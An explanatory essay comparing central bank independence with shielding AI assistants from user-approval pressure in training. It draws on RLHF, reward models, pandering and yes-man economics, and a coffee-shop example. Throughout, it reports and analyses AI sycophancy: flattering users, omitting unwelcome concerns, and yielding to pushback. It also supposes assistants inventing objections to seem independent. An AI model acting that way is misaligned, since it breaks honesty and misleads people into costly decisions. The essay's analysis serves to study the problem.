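# What central bank independence teaches about protecting honest AI advice from user approval

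## How do central banks and AI assistants come under pressure to please?

Central bank independence is the legal and practical protection of a central bank's decisions from direction by elected politicians. Nearly all the major capitalist democracies have it in some form, because central banks sometimes have to do unpopular things that politicians have reasons to want softened. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude face pressure that looks similar. Their developers train them partly on signals of whether people liked their answers, and people do not always like correct answers. Economists have studied political pressure on central banks for decades, and governments have built institutions to limit it. No established literature connects the two subjects, so any comparison is an inference that needs its own argument, and some comparisons fail.

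### What a central bank decides

A central bank's main decision is where to set a short-term interest rate. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets a target range for the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. When it rises, other rates usually follow, and the Cleveland Fed's *Infographic on Inflation* (2023) traces the effect to mortgages, car loans and credit cards. A household with a bigger mortgage payment has less to spend, and one that was about to borrow may wait. Firms whose customers are cutting back then have to keep their prices competitive, as the Bank of England's *How do higher interest rates help to lower inflation?* explains, so prices rise more slowly. Higher rates work even when inflation began with something they cannot undo, such as a jump in energy prices, because they make it harder for other firms to pass on their costs.

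The harm from raising interest rates comes before the benefits. Some borrowers pay more almost at once. Then sales fall, and firms that sell less hire fewer people or lay some off. *The Importance of Fed Independence*, by Ferguson and Hippold, recounts the extreme case, in which the Fed under Paul Volcker, its chairman from 1979 to 1987, raised rates sharply to end a long bout of inflation and triggered a deep recession.

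The benefit comes later. *Monetary policy transmission*, a European Central Bank reference guide by Bobasu, Ciccarelli and Notarpietro, reports averages from hundreds of estimates for the euro area. After an unexpected interest rate rise of a quarter of a percentage point, output is furthest below where it would have been after two years, by about 0.25%. The price level takes four years to reach its largest shortfall, about 0.18%. Havranek and Rusnák (2013), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, pooled 67 older studies and found a shorter average lag for prices, 29 months.

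The size of the benefit is less certain than the order of events. For *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation*, Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues gathered 409 studies and found that researchers tend to publish the large effects that theory predicts and leave odd or insignificant results unpublished. On a simple average, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates lowers output by about 1% and prices by about 0.75%. After correction for the missing results, the figures drop to roughly 0.25% and 0.15%. If that is right, a central bank that raises rates asks people to put up with quite a lot for a modest and distant gain, which makes the decision harder to defend in public.

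### Who wants lower rates, and when

Americans elect a new House of Representatives every 24 months, so even on the 29-month estimate, at least one national election falls between any rate rise and its full effect on prices. Voters in that election will have felt the more expensive loans but not yet most of the benefit.

Those who want lower rates are mainly politicians in office with an election coming. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, described the temptation in a 2010 speech quoted in Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (2025). Lower rates can briefly raise output and employment, which pleases voters and can help a government win an election, but the boost soon fades and the inflation remains. In one formal economic model, the mere expectation that a central bank will give in raises inflation. The Conversation's *Central banks face threats to their independence* reports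 that the British government publicly pressed the Bank of England to cut rates ahead of the July 2024 general election.

Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 to find that about 10% of them face reported political pressure in an average year. In an earlier summary of the work, Binder reported that politicians wanted easier policy in over 90% of cases. Banks with strong legal independence also came under pressure frequently. The count includes only reported pressure, so it would miss a private phone call from a finance minister, and the true figure is probably higher.

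Independence does not stop politicians from asking, then. It is supposed to let officials say no, and four protections do most of that work:

- A mandate is a published statement of what a delegated decision-maker must aim at; since 1977 Congress has charged the Fed with maximum employment and stable prices.
- Delegation hands a decision, or the judging of it, to someone with different incentives from one's own, so that officials who never stand for election choose the interest rate.
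- Tenure protects a post for a fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons.
- Transparency means that the bank publishes its goals, its outlook and its reasoning, so that the legislature and the public can hold it to the mandate.

The mandate and transparency also limit the bank. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* treats them as conditions for giving unelected people so much power. Under this arrangement, elected politicians choose the goal and the bank decides only how to reach it.

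### How developers train an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has a neural network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is very poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, shows one such model continuing a sentence that breaks off just before the name of the US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention John McCain, the calendar, an executive order and the governor of Florida.

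Everything after that is called post-training. First the developer shows the model many examples of good answers, so that it learns to reply to a question instead of continuing it. Then people read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Paid workers still do this. In its 2026 documentation for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions hiring them for "preference selection" and safety tests.

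People cannot judge every answer a model will ever write, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This is the reward model. It gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each about half the time. If answer A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for truth, so if the people comparing answers tend to prefer the flattering one, flattery raises an answer's score just as clarity does.

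The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats thousands of times. Developers usually add a penalty that limits how far the assistant drifts from its starting point.

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone. Lambert also describes a newer method in which a program checks the answer, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Most advice can't be checked this way. Whether someone should have quit a job or opened a shop becomes clear only years later, if ever. So human approval probably matters most on questions where nobody can yet check the answer.

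Besides these comparisons by paid workers, who follow written guidelines, developers collect reactions from users, who have no guidelines. An approval signal is any measure of user satisfaction that a developer uses in training or in product decisions, such as ratings, votes or continued use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list several candidates: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They chose the heart emoji, partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but that was enough to train a reward model on a million examples, which they combined with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In live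 tests, the version of the assistant with the most weight on hearts collected 28% more of them.

The same researchers noticed that the heart model sometimes scored refusals lower, even when refusing was right. Users rarely send a heart to an assistant that has just turned them down, so the penalty came from the data, though nobody at Meta intended it. The team relied on the safety reward model to counteract it.

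At OpenAI, user approval can also shape an assistant during training and then influence which version the company releases. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after it withdrew an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o, that the reward in training reflects whether users like the answers as well as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. Before a release, the company tries the new version on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

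### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when the facts call for correction, qualification or resistance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. An assistant that repeats this answer is sycophantic. If the user had believed the answer was 6, repeating it would have been genuine agreement. How often an assistant agrees with users is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy unless we also know how often those users were right. An assistant that contradicted everyone would score perfectly on this measure but be useless.

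Researchers disagree about whether a warm tone counts as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts politeness, warmth or empathy only when they come at the expense of independent judgement. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that a team at MIT calls flattery and reassurance "verbal" sycophancy, and reserves "numerical" sycophancy for cases where the answer itself moves towards what the user believes. But the MIT researchers also suspect that a kind delivery sometimes helps people take good advice, which is a reason not to lump the two together. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) likewise separates engaging with a person's view from deferring to it. The narrower usage is better for comparing assistants with central banks, because the Fed's chairman can be courteous about a rate rise and still go through with it.

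An assistant can also be sycophantic without saying anything false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when an assistant leaves out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable, matches the user's confidence when the evidence does not support it, or drops a sound position because the user pushed back without a new argument.

### A rate rise and a coffee shop

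On 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the US midterm elections, the Fed raised its target range by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%. Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* that the vote was unanimous and that inflation had been above the 2% target for nearly six years. President Trump, who had nominated the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, had long demanded lower rates and had threatened to cut off trade with many countries unless he got them. Trump called the decision "a raise against Trump", according to Pringle (2026) in *It's a raise against Trump*. He also said he was standing by Warsh, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *How Warsh Raised Rates Without Drawing Trump's Ire*.

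Six weeks later, with inflation at 3.7% and the midterms six days away, the Fed left rates unchanged. Two officials voted for another rise. One was Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump was trying to fire, according to Euronews' *Fed holds rates days before US midterms but two officials dissented* (2026). An outsider cannot easily tell whether the Fed paused in October as a favour to the president's party or for other reasons. If the average lags hold, September's rise will have its full effect on prices between early 2029 and late 2030, after the next presidential election.

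Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that she is going to open a coffee shop with $60,000 of savings. She expects 80 customers a day, 26 days a month, each paying $6 for something that costs her $1.50 to make. Rent and wages come to $12,500 a month. She has already chosen the name, she is plainly excited, and she asks what the assistant thinks.

By her own figures, the shop would earn $9,360 a month after ingredients but lose a little over $3,100 a month overall, so her savings would last about nineteen months. An honest assistant tells her this and adds that she would need about 107 customers a day to break even. It can say so warmly, and it can praise the menu if the menu is good. If she had good reason to expect 120 customers a day, the shop would make about $1,500 a month, and the assistant could honestly agree that the plan worked. A sycophantic assistant calls the plan inspiring, or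 chats about the name and the opening party, without subtracting her costs from her income.

She can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading either answer. The money takes nineteen months to run out, and by then nobody is likely to connect the empty account with the conversation. If she liked the flattering answer, it stays in the training data as a success. The honest answer, like the rate rise, causes displeasure at once and brings its benefit much later, so anyone who counts only the early reactions will undervalue it.

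Pressure can change an AI assistant in a way that it need not change a central banker, and this affects the rest of the comparison. Cook can listen to the president, disagree with him and still vote to raise interest rates, because her opinion is separate from the pressure on it. Training an assistant on approval alone changes the assistant itself, and after enough rounds it may stop giving unwelcome answers. Protecting it from angry users during a conversation would then come too late. We therefore need to ask what the mandate, delegation, tenure and transparency each do to protect a central bank, and whether anything similar could work on a training process.

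## Is flattery by an AI the problem that independence was meant to solve?

Economists have given three main explanations for why monetary policy goes wrong. Policymakers may be unable to keep a promise they were right to make. They may know the right policy but choose the popular one. Or they, or the people they answer to, may not know what the right policy is. These problems need different remedies, so it matters which one an AI assistant has.

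### A promise that is hard to keep

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but its maker will later want to abandon it. *The Politics of Central Bank Independence* (Fernández-Albertos, 2015) traces the monetary version to Kydland and Prescott (1977) and Barro and Gordon (1983). A central bank can briefly boost the economy by allowing more inflation than people expected when they set wages and prices. People know this, so they come to expect the inflation, and the boost disappears.

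A standard version of the model has two lines:

Loss = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

y = π − πᵉ

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation the public expected, and y is output, measured as a percentage above its normal level. The policymaker dislikes inflation but would like output to be k per cent above normal, and λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. In the second line, output exceeds its normal level only if inflation is higher than the public expected.

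Once people have signed their wage agreements, πᵉ is a fixed number. Putting the second line into the first and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives the policymaker's best choice:

π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, so π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ)

If λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and the public expects no inflation, the policymaker does best to create about 1.3%, which raises output by the same amount and cuts the loss from 4 to about 2.7. But the public can work this out too. If it expects 1.3%, the policymaker will choose about 1.8%, and if it expects 1.8%, about 1.9%. Expectations are correct only when πᵉ equals π, and then the formula reduces to π = λk, which is 2%. Output is exactly normal and the loss is 6. A policymaker who could have made a binding promise of zero inflation would have avoided these two points of inflation, known as the inflation bias, and had the same output with a loss of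 only 4.

Nobody in this model is foolish or corrupt, and the policymaker may care only about the public's welfare. The policymaker also can't solve the problem just by choosing zero inflation. If the public still expects 2%, output falls 2% below normal and the loss rises to 9.

Praise could work the same way. Suppose an assistant marks business plans out of ten and adds two points to every mark because users like high marks. Users who know this subtract the two points, so a 9 pleases them no more than a 7 used to. The developer can't easily stop, because users would read an honest 7 as a 5. Everyone would have been better off if the developer could have committed to honest marks at the start. If flattery works like this, it is almost exactly the problem in the model.

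But the parallel holds only if users discount the AI's praise. In the model, expectations catch up with inflation. If the public kept expecting zero inflation forever, the policymaker would get the extra output every year. Similarly, users who take praise at face value will keep rewarding it. The harm is then that people believe the praise and act on it, rather than that praise loses its meaning.

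### Do users discount flattery?

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel they had been in. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it a little less and thought it less objective, but the banner did not reliably make them less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

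So people seem to lower their opinion of a flattering AI more readily than they discount what it tells them. The study doesn't rule out a small discount, because the plausible range for the warning's effect on people's belief that they were right runs from a fall of 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of 0.03. One short conversation under a warning banner is also a poor substitute for the years of experience that teach the public what to expect from a central bank.

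Experience might not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who reason perfectly from the evidence they have. Each user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In some fraction of its replies, the chatbot offers whatever best supports the opinion the user has just expressed. The paper measures how often users become 99% sure of the false claim. Users who knew the chatbot might flatter them did much better than users who didn't. They tended to notice and stop relying on a chatbot that flattered in most of its replies, but one that flattered in 10% to 50% of replies still misled them significantly more often than an impartial chatbot did. Informed users also found it harder to see through a chatbot that picked convenient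 truths than one that made things up.

Discounting what an AI says protects users best against crude flattery. If users withdraw their approval when they notice flattery, training on approval should favour moderate flattery that they don't notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes what happens to users who discount nothing. The chatbot gives a user examples chosen to fit her theory, she treats them as independent evidence, and she becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

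Time inconsistency therefore explains only some flattery well. It fits best where one person sees many verdicts from the same assistant and can learn how strong its praise usually is, as a teacher might after reading its comments on thirty essays. It fits the coffee shop case badly, because the user asks once about one plan and has nothing to compare "inspiring" with.

Users may have a time-inconsistency problem too. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, note that people who say what they want from AI mention truthfulness more than almost anything else, yet participants in their experiments rated the assistant built for accuracy lower on respect and satisfaction. Someone can sincerely ask for blunt criticism one day and resent it the next. This differs from the inflation model, in which the policymaker's tastes never change. It is also simpler to remedy, because the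 user can leave a standing instruction to be blunt and try to keep it in place.

### Telling people what they already believe

Pandering means choosing what the audience already believes is right, despite having better information, to keep its approval. It does not require anyone to discount anything. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole work out when pandering happens and when it is worth protecting officials from the public to prevent it.

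In their model, an official makes two decisions, each between two options. The official knows which option is right, while the public has only a hunch that is right more than half the time. Some officials share the public's aims and some don't, and the public can't tell them apart. A "politician" has to win re-election between the two decisions, while a "judge" keeps the post regardless.

Suppose the public learns nothing about the first decision before it votes. A politician who cares more about staying in office than about getting that decision right will always choose the popular option, regardless of what the politician knows. Let p be the chance that the popular option is right and c the chance that the official shares the public's aims. Over two decisions, the public can expect 2p right answers if it decides for itself, 2c from a judge, and p + c from a politician. Since p + c always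 lies between 2p and 2c, a politician is never the best choice. The public should hand the decision to a judge if c is bigger than p, and decide for itself if p is bigger. Maskin and Tirole get a different result when officials care less about office. Politicians then follow their own judgement, voters can remove some of those with the wrong aims, and politicians do better than judges.

Protecting an adviser from users' displeasure improves its advice only if it would be right more often than they are. Suppose users' own opinions are right 60% of the time. An adviser that has to please them repeats those opinions, so it is also right 60% of the time and its advice adds nothing. An insulated adviser that is right 80% of the time would give 20 more right answers in every 100, while one that is right 50% of the time would give 10 fewer.

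Expertise alone is not enough for an adviser to be right 80 times in 100. An adviser might identify the better option nine times in ten but, in a third of cases, serve an aim opposed to the user's and recommend the other option. It would then be right about 63 times in 100, barely better than the users. Anyone who wants to insulate an AI assistant from its users therefore has to show both that it knows more than they do and that it serves their aims.

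Now suppose that the truth sometimes comes out before the user judges the advice. She approves of advice she knows was right and disapproves of advice she knows was wrong. If she doesn't know, she approves of advice that agrees with her. Suppose the adviser that is right 80% of the time disagrees with her. Her own opinion is right 60% of the time, so the disagreement lowers the adviser's chance of being right to about 73% (0.8 × 0.4, divided by the sum of 0.8 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.6).

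| How often the truth emerges before she judges | Chance of approval if the adviser disagrees | Chance of approval if it agrees | Right answers from an adviser that seeks only approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% | 60 in 100 |
| Half the time | 36% | 64% | 60 in 100 |
| Nine times in ten | 65% | 35% | 80 in 100 |

Above about 69%, an adviser that acts only to win approval switches to giving its honest opinion. The adviser that is right only half the time would never win more approval by disagreeing, however quickly the truth emerged, so it would repeat the user's opinion and be right 60 times in 100. Fast feedback thus produces the better result with either adviser, without anyone having to know beforehand which one is good. That knowledge is necessary when feedback is slow, because insulating the wrong adviser makes things worse.

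Maskin and Tirole's general result is similar. Officials in their model know the right answer for certain, so they no longer all pander once the chance of exposure reaches one half, however badly they want to stay in office. If exposure is likely enough, even officials with the wrong aims choose the right option, because they want the approval of voters who will soon know which option was right. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials who cannot be voted out are most useful when the public is poorly informed, information is hard to acquire and feedback is slow. All three conditions apply to the woman with the coffee shop, who rates the answer within seconds but runs out of money nineteen months later.

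They also find that a politician has less reason than a judge to pay for information about the right decision, and more reason to pay for opinion polls. If the same holds for AI, training an assistant on user approval should improve its ability to guess what the user thinks, including from earlier conversations, more than it improves its understanding of the subject.

Maskin and Tirole cite suggestive evidence from real officials. American states with elected judges see more employment-discrimination charges filed, and states with elected utility regulators have lower household electricity prices. The lower prices could be pandering, if they leave too little money for repairs, or they could be what customers ought to get. Telling pandering apart from responsiveness requires knowing what the right decision was.

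Officials may also pander to seem competent. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) summarizes a 2001 model by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts in which an unpopular choice carries a heavier burden of proof. If the public probably won't find out who was right, the advice to an incumbent is "When in doubt, do the popular thing." Likewise, an assistant that contradicts a confident user may look ignorant to her, even if she doesn't want flattery.

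*Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024) challenges the assumption that office-seekers lean towards popular opinion. It finds that the wish to look well informed may instead lead them to overreact to their private information. Similarly, an assistant whose raters took criticism as a sign of intelligence could learn to invent objections. This would be as dishonest as flattery, but the assistant would look independent if judged by how often it disagreed with people.

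In all these models, voters want the right decision and reward the wrong one only because they don't know better. Users may also enjoy agreement for its own sake, which these models leave out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) cites research suggesting that people value thinking well of themselves and judge an algorithm fairer when it decides in their favour. Faster feedback will help a user who is mistaken but may do little for one who wants comfort, so the 69% figure is probably too optimistic.

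### When the trouble is ignorance

Romer and Romer (1997), in *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, argue that economists have overemphasized time inconsistency as a cause of bad policy. They think lack of knowledge is a more common cause, and they distinguish between the limits of expert knowledge, what policymakers fail to learn, and what politicians and voters don't understand.

After the First World War, nobody knew much about how long interest rates take to work. The Fed tightened policy in November 1919, saw no immediate effect, and tightened again in January and June 1920. This caused a severe downturn that the Fed had largely not intended. In 1992 and 1993, Viktor Gerashchenko, the head of Russia's central bank, believed that rapidly expanding credit to state enterprises would raise supply and so reduce inflation. The policy produced massive inflation. Gerashchenko's belief was sincere,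 and better-informed economists could have corrected it, but more independence would not have helped.

Politicians' behaviour also supports Romer and Romer's view. Newly elected leaders of the left have often pressed for looser policy early in their terms, then suffered when the central bank had to tighten before the next election. A politician calculating how to win re-election would have wanted tight policy early and loose policy later. Romer and Romer add that the pressure for lower rates comes mostly from outside central banks, from people who see the immediate benefit but don't understand the later harm.

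Time inconsistency and public ignorance are separate arguments for independence, and they call for different remedies. If the problem is time inconsistency, the government should appoint people whose preferences differ from the public's, such as the central banker Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985, who dislikes inflation unusually strongly. If the problem is ignorance, it should appoint people who want what the public wants and know better how to get it. These remedies can conflict. A binding rule prevents broken promises but also prevents anyone from using what economists learn later. Long terms protect officials from badly informed voters, but they also protect incompetent officials. A rule that an assistant must never change its answer under pressure would likewise keep it from correcting mistakes when users are right or have a good argument.

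It is therefore worth finding out whether an assistant's bad answer comes from ignorance or pandering, for example by asking the same question twice, with the user favouring a different answer each time. An assistant that sides with her both times is pandering, while one that gives the same wrong answer both times doesn't know the right one. Naveed and Fain's work suggests that ignorance is often not the problem. They gave the same model different instructions and then pressed it to abandon its answers. It was accurate 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first and 9% when told to put agreement first, though it had the same knowledge in both cases.

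The evaluator's ignorance often matters more. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) shows how it leads employees to agree with their boss even when the boss sincerely wants the truth. *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain terms. A boss needs to estimate some number and has a rough idea of it. An employee can get a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check the employee's effort only by seeing how close their two estimates are. So the boss rewards a close estimate, and the employee gains by finding out what the boss thinks.

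Suppose a café owner believes the best price for a coffee is about $6, while an employee's careful research points to $5. The owner isn't vain and wants to know the right price, but would judge a report of $5 sloppy and a report of $5.90 diligent. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better without any performance pay, accepting less effort to keep its employees honest.

This model is the closest of these to how developers train assistants. A person comparing two answers on a subject she doesn't know well has little except her own opinion to judge them by, so the answer closer to that opinion will tend to look better informed. This can happen even if she doesn't enjoy flattery, and it can happen to a conscientious paid worker with written guidelines as well as to a user. Telling raters to reward only accuracy won't solve this if they can't tell which answer is accurate.

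*Why Yes Men* argues that the model doesn't fit real bosses. A boss who wanted honest estimates would hide their own opinion until the report came in, but bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. Users do too. The woman with the coffee shop announces her decision before she asks for advice, and could hardly get useful advice without describing it. The developer has more freedom, because it can ask someone who never sees her opinion to judge the answer.

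### Which explanation fits which advice

When the user can check an answer almost at once, approval is a fairly good guide to its quality, and the assistant needs little protection from it. Approval can still mislead, though, because a program can run perfectly today and contain a flaw that nobody finds for a year.

The pandering and yes-man models apply best to advice about businesses, careers, health and family quarrels, because feedback is slow and the user has usually revealed what she hopes to hear. Protection from user approval can help most here, provided the assistant knows more than the user. On parts of these questions it doesn't, since the woman knows far better than any assistant whether she could bear to get up at five every morning.

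Time inconsistency is mainly a problem when an AI praises or grades work, and ignorance is mainly a problem when it makes forecasts. If nobody can know whether the street outside the shop will be busier in two years, an independent assistant has no better answer than a dependent one, and both should say that they don't know. A user's ignorance is easier to fix than time inconsistency because explanation can help. In the inflation model, everyone already understands the situation, so explaining it changes nothing. But if someone hasn't subtracted her costs from her income, an assistant can show her the subtraction, and a flattering answer is then much less likely to please her.

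### Where the comparison breaks down

A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole country, so economists, journalists and opposition politicians all examine the same decision, and everyone can learn what they find. An assistant gives millions of people separate answers in private. It can tell each of two quarrelling spouses that the other is to blame, and neither may find out. Politicians who made contradictory promises to two towns would be much more likely to be caught. Maskin and Tirole suggest that newspapers and television networks also pander, by confirming their audiences' prejudices. An assistant may have more in common with a newspaper than with a central bank governor, although a newspaper prints the same front page for all its readers.

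Because the audiences are separate, there is also no single p. A cardiologist is right about a heart drug far more often than most patients are, so an assistant that should hold firm against a patient might do well to defer to the cardiologist. A central bank cannot vary its independence from one citizen to another in this way.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, a politician who panders before the election still knows better and follows their own judgement afterwards, so the public can expect c right answers from the second decision. An assistant gets no such second period, because training on approval changes the assistant itself. If the developer removed the thumbs-up button tomorrow, the flattery would remain until further training changed it. But this also means that a developer can in principle train an assistant that has no tendency to seek approval, whereas no constitution can make a politician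 stop wanting to be re-elected.

Finally, a central bank makes decisions, whereas an assistant only advises. When the Fed raises rates, a borrower who disagrees pays more anyway. The woman can hear that her shop will lose money and open it regardless, or keep asking other assistants until one endorses the idea. This weakens the usual democratic complaint against independence, because honest advice takes no decision away from her. It also limits what independence can achieve, since an assistant can't help her once she stops consulting it.

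## Does central bank independence work, and how do we know?

If the models of inflation bias and pandering are right, countries that protect their central banks from politicians should have lower inflation. Economists have tested this for more than thirty years and found that, on the whole, they do. But the early evidence was weaker than it looked, and it is still hard to tell which protections matter.

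### Scoring independence from the law

Economists first had to measure independence, and most did so by reading laws. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored central bank statutes in 72 countries over four decades and combined the scores into a single number for each country. A long fixed term for the governor raises a bank's score, for instance, and a minister's right to overrule the bank lowers it.

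Most later indices build on this one. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) covers 192 countries and sorts the legal provisions into four groups: personnel, objectives, policy formulation and limits on lending. The first three correspond roughly to tenure, mandate and delegation. Limits on lending are a different kind of protection, because they keep a government from paying its bills with money the central bank creates for it. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli 2024) covers 155 countries, going back to 1923, and counts 370 reforms. An earlier version of that index used 42 criteria, according to the Quality of Government Institute.

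People can score the same law differently. In *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) found striking differences between the indices for some central banks, although the indices share a common origin. The recent trend is also in some doubt. Romelli counts 35 reforms since 2016 that raised independence and only 7 that lowered it, but Eijffinger and de Haan point out that Garriga finds numerous reductions over the past two decades.

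A bigger problem is that politicians can ignore a law or work around it. Turkey's president has dismissed central bank governors more than once, and a dismissal need not change a country's legal score. Cukierman and colleagues knew this, so they also counted how often governors were replaced and used a questionnaire that specialists answered for 23 countries. Counting replacements can mislead too. A governor who always obeys the finance minister never needs replacing, so a completely captive bank could look very stable.

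The gap between law and practice seems large. In the International Monetary Fund paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) found almost no relationship between the legal independence scores of 28 central banks and how often their governors changed for political reasons.

### Independent banks and low inflation

The best-known early result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank, but political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. The inflation-bias model predicts this pattern. Textbooks still print the chart. Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*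 plots average inflation from 1955 to 1988 against independence and shows lower inflation in countries with more independent central banks.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their central bank laws. Some may dislike inflation more than others. People often explain Germany's low inflation this way, and trace the dislike to the country's terrible past experience with high inflation. A public that hates inflation will probably vote for governments that avoid it, and may also want an independent central bank.

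Suppose there are twenty countries. Ten of them hate inflation and would keep it at 3% with or without an independent central bank, and eight of these have one. The other ten tolerate inflation of 7%, and two of these have independent central banks. Average inflation is then 3.8% in the countries with independent banks and 6.2% in the rest. Independence appears to lower inflation by 2.4 percentage points, although in this example it has no effect.

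Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tried to deal with this by controlling for more of the differences between countries. They studied 62 countries from 1973 to 1994 and added measures of openness to trade, political stability, the government's need for revenue and earlier inflation. With these held constant, central bank independence had almost no role in explaining inflation. Countries that traded more had lower inflation, perhaps because a sudden loosening of monetary policy weakens the currency, which hurts more in a country that imports a lot. Governments that had trouble collecting ordinary taxes relied more on inflation. Campillo and Miron also note that Cukierman and colleagues had found the expected relationship only in rich countries, and the opposite one in poorer countries.

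Controlling for earlier inflation may hide some of the effect the study was looking for, though. Central bank laws usually change slowly, so a country's earlier inflation may itself be partly the result of how independent its bank was. I would not read "almost no role" as proof that independence does nothing, but it does mean that the simple correlation is weak evidence that independence lowers inflation.

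Later work has not settled the matter. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies which found that the general quality of a country's institutions mattered but central bank independence had no significant effect. Most of these countries had already given their banks a good deal of independence by the period studied, so there was less variation from which to detect an effect. The newer evidence on poorer countries is more favourable. Garriga and Rodriguez (2019) found that, in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013, inflation was lower where the law gave the bank more independence. The effect was stronger in more democratic countries but also present in the others.

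Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, suggest one reason studies disagree. They found that reforms reduced inflation mainly in countries with intermediate constraints on politicians. Where constraints were already strong, there was probably little abuse left to prevent, and where they were very weak, politicians could ignore the new law. They also found a "seesaw effect", in which a government that can no longer use monetary policy for its own ends spends more instead.

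### What happens after a reform

A country's history and its attitude to inflation change slowly, so comparing the same country before and after a reform holds them roughly constant. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a European Central Bank working paper, makes this comparison for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Reforms that increased independence made central banks more credible and led to greater monetary discipline, meaning that the banks avoided creating too much money. Larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on discipline, and the effects were strongest in democracies.

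Central bank independence improves credibility modestly. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports that an average-sized reform raised credibility, defined as how close inflation came to the official target, by 6% after ten years.

Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, likewise found that independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, partly because inflation persists. If a reform takes half a percentage point off inflation each year and 80% of any change carries over into the next year, inflation is 0.5 points lower after one year, 0.9 after two, and eventually 2.5 (0.5 divided by 0.2). If 90% carried over, the eventual effect would be 5 points. A small error in estimating persistence can therefore double the estimated long-run effect, which is a reason to trust the direction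 of these results more than their size. According to SUERF's *Long run inflation central bank independence matters*, the long-run gains seem to be greatest for less developed countries with less credible central banks.

Governments also choose when to reform. If voters tire of inflation, they may elect a government that gives the central bank independence, cuts the deficit and opens the country to trade, all within a few years. Comparing the country with its own past won't separate the effects of these changes. The reform studies are better evidence than the old cross-country charts, but they can't rule out that a change in public opinion caused both the law and the lower inflation.

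### Counting the pressure

Some economists have looked at what politicians do rather than what the law allows. Binder counted cases of political pressure on 118 central banks and recorded whether each bank resisted or gave in. Binder reported in an earlier version of the work that about 39% of the banks came under pressure at least once between 2010 and early 2019. In the first quarter of 2019, 14% were under pressure, the highest quarterly share in the data. Pressure was more likely where the executive was left-wing or nationalist, where it faced few checks, or where elections were not very competitive.

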